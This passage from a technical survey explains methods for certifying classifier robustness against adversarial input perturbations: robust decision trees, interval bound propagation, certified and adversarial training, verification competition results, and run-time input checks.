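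Vos and Verwer remove the inner quantifier for decision trees. A tree's prediction stays correct under every allowed change to an input exactly when every leaf that the perturbation set overlaps has the correct label. Certification therefore takes polynomial time, and the search for a robust tree of a given size is in NP instead of Σ₂ᴾ.

The search becomes a single mixed-integer program (MIP). For each example and each node, one variable records whether the attacker can send the example left and another whether the attacker can send it right. Both may be true, whereas exactly one would be true without an attacker. If every move on the path to a leaf is possible and the leaf has the wrong label, the program counts an error for that example. The solver picks the features, thresholds and leaf labels that minimize the number of errors.

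Suppose a decision tree has one decision node and one feature. The examples 0.2 and 0.45 have label −, the example 0.8 has label +, and the attacker can move each by up to 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the tree classifies all three correctly before an attack, but the attacker can move the second example anywhere from 0.35 to 0.55. That example can reach both leaves, so it counts as an error. With a threshold of 0.6, each example can reach only the correct leaf.

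If the solver proves that the smallest number of errors is above zero, no tree of that depth is robust on the whole list. This is the same kind of answer as "false" for the 2QBF.

Vos and Verwer tested six versions of their method and two earlier methods on eight datasets, with three perturbation radii each and 30 minutes per tree. The average accuracy under attack ranged from 69.2% to 73.5%. The best version solved a MIP, starting from a tree built by GROOT, a greedy method that chooses one comparison at a time. Another version used MaxSAT, a variant of SAT in which the solver satisfies as many of certain clauses as it can. This version found good trees sooner, but the others had caught up after 30 minutes.

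The solver could prove optimality only up to depth 2 for most datasets, and up to depth 4 for some. Where the optimum was known, GROOT's trees reached at least 92% of the optimal score in all but one case, where they reached 87%. Greedy methods can still fail badly. On an artificial dataset whose label depends on a combination of two features, neither feature is useful by itself, so the greedy methods found no good first comparison.

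Vos and Verwer recommend their method for up to a few thousand examples with tens of features, which rules out most image collections. The shortcut also works only for a single tree. For ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees, earlier researchers used a MIP just to find the attacks.

### Fixing the first layer's outputs

A neural network can have far too many regions to list this way. Jannis Kurtz and Bubacarr Bah therefore use, in *Efficient and Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Methods for Training Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, a condition that is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. Their networks have activations of 0 and 1 and weights that are either real numbers between −1 and 1 or taken from {−1, 0, 1}. The condition is that no perturbation changes the output of any first-layer neuron. The second layer then always receives the same bits, so the label can't change.

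We can write this condition without a quantifier. Suppose a neuron has weights w and outputs 1 when its weighted sum w · x is at least λ. An attacker who can change each input by up to r can move the sum by at most r times the sum of the absolute weights, written ‖w‖₁. The neuron's output therefore stays the same exactly when

**w · x − r‖w‖₁ ≥ λ or w · x + r‖w‖₁ < λ.**

The first inequality keeps the neuron's output at 1, and the second keeps it at 0. Adding this requirement for every first-layer neuron and every example gives a MIP over the weights, with no variables for the attacker.

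The condition can reject robust networks. Take three examples with two inputs each: (0, 0) with label −, and (2.1, 1) and (1, −2.1) with label +. The attacker can move each input by up to 1, so the perturbation sets are three squares that don't overlap. Consider a network with two hidden neurons:

- Neuron A outputs 1 when x₁ ≤ 1.05.
- Neuron B outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ −1.05.

The network gives the label − when both neurons output 1, and + otherwise. It is robust on all three examples. In the third square, x₁ runs from 0 to 2, so the attacker can change the output of A. The label stays + because B outputs 0 throughout that square, but the condition still rejects the network.

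No network of any size satisfies the condition on these examples. Each first-layer neuron divides the plane along a straight line, and under the condition this line cannot cross any square. A line that separates the first two squares must pass through the narrow gap between x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 1.1, so it is almost vertical and crosses the third square further down. Every permitted neuron therefore gives the same output on the first two examples, although they have different labels. If a solver finds no solution, it has proved only that no weights meet the stricter condition.

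Kurtz and Bah tested the method on three small datasets with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. They scaled all features to lie between 0 and 1. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test data, in percent, for different training radii r:

| Dataset | r = 0 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Share of largest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 95.8 | 95.9 | 96.6 | 95.9 | 85.3 | 67.7 | 65.5 |
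| Iris flowers | 89.5 | 83.9 | 62.4 | 56.3 | 30.3 | 28.2 | 33.3 |
| Boston housing | 77.2 | 73.2 | 70.5 | 63.4 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 50.6 |

Using a small radius did not reduce accuracy on the breast cancer data. At the largest radius, all three networks were about as accurate as a classifier that gives the same output for every input, or less accurate. Setting all weights to zero produces such a classifier, which always satisfies the condition because no perturbation changes its output. Some of the loss in accuracy may be unavoidable, since large perturbation sets around differently labelled examples can overlap.

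Kurtz and Bah also changed every feature of the test examples by 0.1 in a random direction. Training with r = 0.1 raised accuracy under this attack from 95.3% to 95.8% on the breast cancer data, but lowered it from 82.4% to 55.8% on the iris data and from 73.9% to 63.4% on the housing data. Random changes are much weaker than the worst case, so these figures are weak evidence of how the networks would perform under real attacks.

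The guarantee is also narrower in practice than in the model. To save time, Kurtz and Bah solved the problem in 20 steps, each using the constraints for a random batch of only 32 or 64 examples. Each step's solution is therefore guaranteed to be robust only on the examples in its batch.

### Interval bounds

Bound propagation extends the idea to every layer and lets the neurons' outputs vary. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, calculates a lower and an upper bound for each neuron from the bounds of the previous layer. If the lower bound of the correct label's score exceeds the upper bound of every other score, the network is robust on the whole perturbation set.

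Take the neuron ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ − 0.2) with inputs 0.5 and 0.2, each of which the attacker can change by 0.1:

1. x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so 2x₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2.
2. x₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so −3x₂ lies between −0.9 and −0.3. The negative weight swaps the two ends.
3. The sum, including the bias, lies between −0.3 and 0.7.
4. ReLU replaces the negative part with zero, so the output lies between 0 and 0.7.

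For a single neuron, these bounds are exact because the attacker can reach both ends. Errors arise when several neurons depend on the same input, because the method treats their outputs as if they could vary independently. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places x − x between −1 and 1, although the true value is always 0.

This can make the method reject a robust network. Suppose that x lies between 0 and 1.5 and that the margin, the correct label's score minus the other label's, is

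ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x).

The true margin is always 1, so the network is robust. But the first term lies between 1 and 2.5 and the second between 0 and 1.5, so the bounds for the difference are −0.5 and 2.5, which proves nothing. Another network computes the same margin for every x:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)).

Here −x is never positive, so the inner ReLU is exactly 0, both bounds on the margin are 1, and interval bounds prove this network robust. Whether the method succeeds therefore depends on the weights and layers that compute a function, not only on the function itself.

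### Which functions have interval-provable networks?

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) uses a similar pair of networks to motivate a general theorem. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any error δ > 0, there is a single ReLU network whose interval bounds are close to the range of f on every box of inputs in the set. On each box, the lower bound is within δ of the minimum of f and the upper bound is within δ of the maximum.

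The proof cuts f into horizontal slices of height at most δ/2 and builds a small network for each slice. The interval output of such a network can't exceed the height of its slice. At most four slices can add error, two at the lower end and two at the upper end, so each end is off by at most δ. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem from ReLU to a wide class of activation functions.

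The theorem implies that interval bounds don't rule out robust classification in principle. If some network keeps a margin of at least 1 on every perturbation set, applying the theorem to its margin with δ = ½ gives a new network with an interval-provable margin of at least ½. But the theorem doesn't limit the new network's size or give a practical way to train it. A fixed architecture may have robust weights but none that interval bounds can prove robust.

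*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves two results in the other direction. One is that for any network that classifies as few as three points, some true statement about its behaviour around those points has no interval proof. This doesn't conflict with the earlier theorem, because the quantifiers come in a different order. In the earlier theorem, the network is chosen to suit a given function and allowed error. Here the network is given first, and the unprovable statement is chosen to suit it.

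The second result concerns networks with one hidden layer. For any radius α below 1, there is a set of points, spaced 2 apart and numbering on the order of 1/α, that no such network can classify with an interval proof of robustness at radius α. The perturbation sets don't overlap, so robust classifiers for these points exist.

### Certified training

Certified training uses the bounds while the weights are changing. For each example, it subtracts each other score's upper bound from the lower bound of the correct label's score. It then computes the usual training error from these pessimistic differences and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. In the ∃∀ formula, this replaces "for all δ, the label is correct" with "the bounds prove that the label is correct", a condition that depends only on the weights.

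Tighter bounds would reject fewer robust networks, but training with them consistently gives worse results than training with plain intervals, according to Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. They cite an explanation from earlier research, that tighter bounds are hard to optimize because they can jump or change in complicated ways when the weights change slightly. Interval training also pushes a network towards weights for which the intervals are tight, as in the second of the two equivalent networks above.

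The price is accuracy. Training on interval bounds alone restricts the weights so heavily that the network often does worse on unaltered inputs.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training keeps the original condition but replaces "for all" with a search. It tries to solve

**minimize over W: the average over examples of max over δ ∈ Δ of error(W, x + δ, y).**

Finding the true maximum is too slow, so the usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts near the example and repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that increases the error fastest. If a step leaves the perturbation set, PGD moves the input back to the nearest allowed point. The training program then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the resulting input and repeats the process with new examples.

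Adversarial training with PGD resembles the counterexample-guided loop, but both of its steps are weaker. The loop's certifier finds an attack whenever one exists, while PGD can miss it. The error that PGD finds is therefore only a lower bound on the worst error, and a low value does not prove robustness. SoundnessBench, a collection of test problems for verifiers, deliberately includes networks with counterexamples that PGD is unlikely to find. The loop also keeps every counterexample as a constraint, whereas a weight update in adversarial training can undo what an earlier update achieved.

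Adversarial training also lowers accuracy somewhat. When Marro and Lombardi trained small networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images was 48% to 56% with ordinary training and 45% to 51% with adversarial training. It fell to 32% to 37% when they also pushed the networks towards weights that are easier to verify.

Recent methods combine the two approaches by minimizing a weighted average of the error under attack, which is below the true worst-case error, and the error computed from interval bounds, which is above it. The average can be above or below the true worst-case error, so it doesn't prove robustness by itself, but minimizing it avoids much of the accuracy loss of pure interval training.

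Melis and colleagues replace the first part with a comparison between two networks. They train a "teacher" network with adversarial training, then train a second network with the same architecture to give attacked inputs the label probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered inputs. In their tests, copying the teacher's outputs gave up to 5.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than copying its internal features. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also uses an adversarially trained teacher and improves the average trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and two reduced versions of ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

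### Certification after training

All these networks must be certified after training. The leading verifiers combine bound propagation with branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller cases whenever the bounds are too loose. For the margin ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), one split is enough. If x is between 0 and 0.75, the first term is between 1 and 1.75 and the second is between 0 and 0.75, so the margin is at least 0.25. The other half of the range gives the same bound.

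Many verifiers also use linear bounds, which express each neuron's limits in terms of the inputs. In this example, they would record the two terms as x + 1 and x, so x would cancel and they would compute a margin of exactly 1 without splitting. In the worst case, the number of splits still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for convolutional networks produced by state-of-the-art certified training. The networks have seven layers, and the "wide" versions have more units per layer. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. TinyImageNet contains images of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes.

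| Dataset and largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Certified accuracy counts undecided images as failures, so the wide network at 2/255 could be robust on up to 74.6% of the images and the standard one on up to 72.6%. The standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the results don't show which network is more robust.

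On CIFAR-10, these figures are well above the 30.49% and 22.55% that Jia and Rinard's larger binarized network reached at the same two radii. But progress at the larger radius, 8/255, has been slow. In 2019, Baader and colleagues listed 32.04% as the best certified accuracy at that radius, for a network with 49.49% accuracy on unaltered images. Since then, certified accuracy has risen by about three and a half points and ordinary accuracy by almost eight.

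Other work certifies a classifier that adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common prediction. These guarantees hold with high probability and usually concern Euclidean distance, so they are not comparable with those in the table. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, and 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5. On CIFAR-10, a change of length 0.75 spread evenly over all 3,072 pixel values moves each value by about 3.5 on a scale of 0 to 255.

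### Network sizes in the verification competition

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition in which verifiers try to prove or refute properties of given networks within a time limit. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 sets of problems. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, an image classifier for ImageNet. The largest size is a little misleading, because the VGG-16 set has only 18 problems, and in some of them the attacker can change just one pixel.

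The competition also included three binarized networks for traffic signs, each with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. Two keep some real-valued parameters for batch normalization and recognize 95% to 96% of the German signs. The third, whose parameters are all binary, recognizes 82%.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had also won the previous year. It decided 160 of 200 problems on CIFAR-100 networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, a set from which the organizers had removed many easy problems. It decided 38 of 60 problems from the certified networks in the table above, where the problems were chosen to include many hard cases.

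Verifiers can be wrong. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. According to Ladner and colleagues, a long-term goal is to require verifiers to supply a checkable proof when they find no attack.

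### Checking inputs at run time

Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack leaves the weights as they are. At inference time, it runs an exact attack on each input to find the distance to the nearest input that the network labels differently. If that distance is greater than ε, the system returns the network's label. Otherwise it flags the input, and a person or a slower, more robust model can decide.

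The guarantee follows from the symmetry of distance. Suppose an attacker changes x into x′, at most ε away, and the network gives the two different labels. Then x is also a differently labelled input within ε of x′, so the check on x′ finds an attack and the system flags it. No attack of size up to ε can therefore produce a changed label without a flag. (The printed theorem has "greater than or equal to ε", but the argument covers sizes up to ε.)

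For example, suppose a classifier outputs + when a number x is at least 0, and ε is 1. An attacker who moves 0.3 to −0.5 changes the label, but the system flags −0.5 because it is within 1 of 0, where the label changes. An attacker who can move the input by 2 can reach −1.7, which gets the label − and no flag.

The guarantee protects only the network's original label for x, which may already be wrong. An attacker can also make the system flag an input it would otherwise accept. In the example, the system would accept 1.5, but a change of 1 turns the input into 0.5, which the system flags. If the network is fragile almost everywhere, the system flags almost everything, so Marro and Lombardi recommend combining it with robust training.

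The attacks a check covers also depend on how distance is measured. A check with L∞ radius ε covers every attack whose Euclidean length is at most ε. A check with Euclidean radius ε covers all L∞ attacks only up to size ε/√n for a network with n inputs, or ε/28 for an MNIST image.

Each input requires an exact attack, which is NP-hard. Marro and Lombardi's experiments averaged 1.1 core-hours per image. At that rate, processing 1,000 images a day would require about 46 processor cores running continuously, though checking a single radius may be faster than finding the exact distance.

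Checks that need less computation each give half of the guarantee. A heuristic attack flags an input only if a differently labelled one lies within ε, but it may miss some such inputs. Bound propagation flags all of them, but it may also flag inputs that have no differently labelled neighbour within ε.

In Marro and Lombardi's tests, heuristic attacks overestimated the exact distance by less than one grey level in 80% of MNIST cases and 98% of CIFAR-10 cases. The error was also predictable, so a designer could correct for most of it, though without a proof.

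An attacker who can change the input by more than ε has to find an input that gets the wrong label and is itself robust. For an attacker with radius ε′ > ε, the problem is:

**∃x′ within ε′ of x: f(x′) is a label the attacker wants, and ∀x″ within ε of x′: f(x″) = f(x′).**

The attacker now has to solve the two-quantifier problem, which in robust training falls to the defender. Marro and Lombardi proved that the attacker's problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for ReLU networks, while running the defence is only NP-hard. They also showed that attacking a classifier is at most one level of the polynomial hierarchy harder than running it, so the gap can't be larger.

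As with robust training, Σ₂ᴾ-completeness describes only the worst case. If ε′ is much larger than ε, the attack can be easy, because the attacker may be able to turn the input into an ordinary example of another class. Completeness therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular network is protected beyond ε.

### What each method keeps

The alternatives keep different parts of what an answer to the 2QBF would give the designer:

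| Method | Usable weights | Proof of robustness | Proof that no robust weights exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust decision trees | Yes, as a tree | Yes, on the training examples that the tree gets right under attack | Yes, for trees of the chosen depth, if the solver finishes |
| Fixed first-layer outputs | Yes | Yes, on correctly classified examples included in the constraints | No, only that no weights meet the stricter condition |
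| Certified training | Yes | Yes, on each example that the bounds or a verifier can prove | No |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Only where a verifier succeeds afterwards | No |
| Voting over noisy copies | Yes | With high probability, for the vote | No |
| Counter-Attack | No, it uses existing weights | For each accepted input, that the label is the same everywhere within ε | No |
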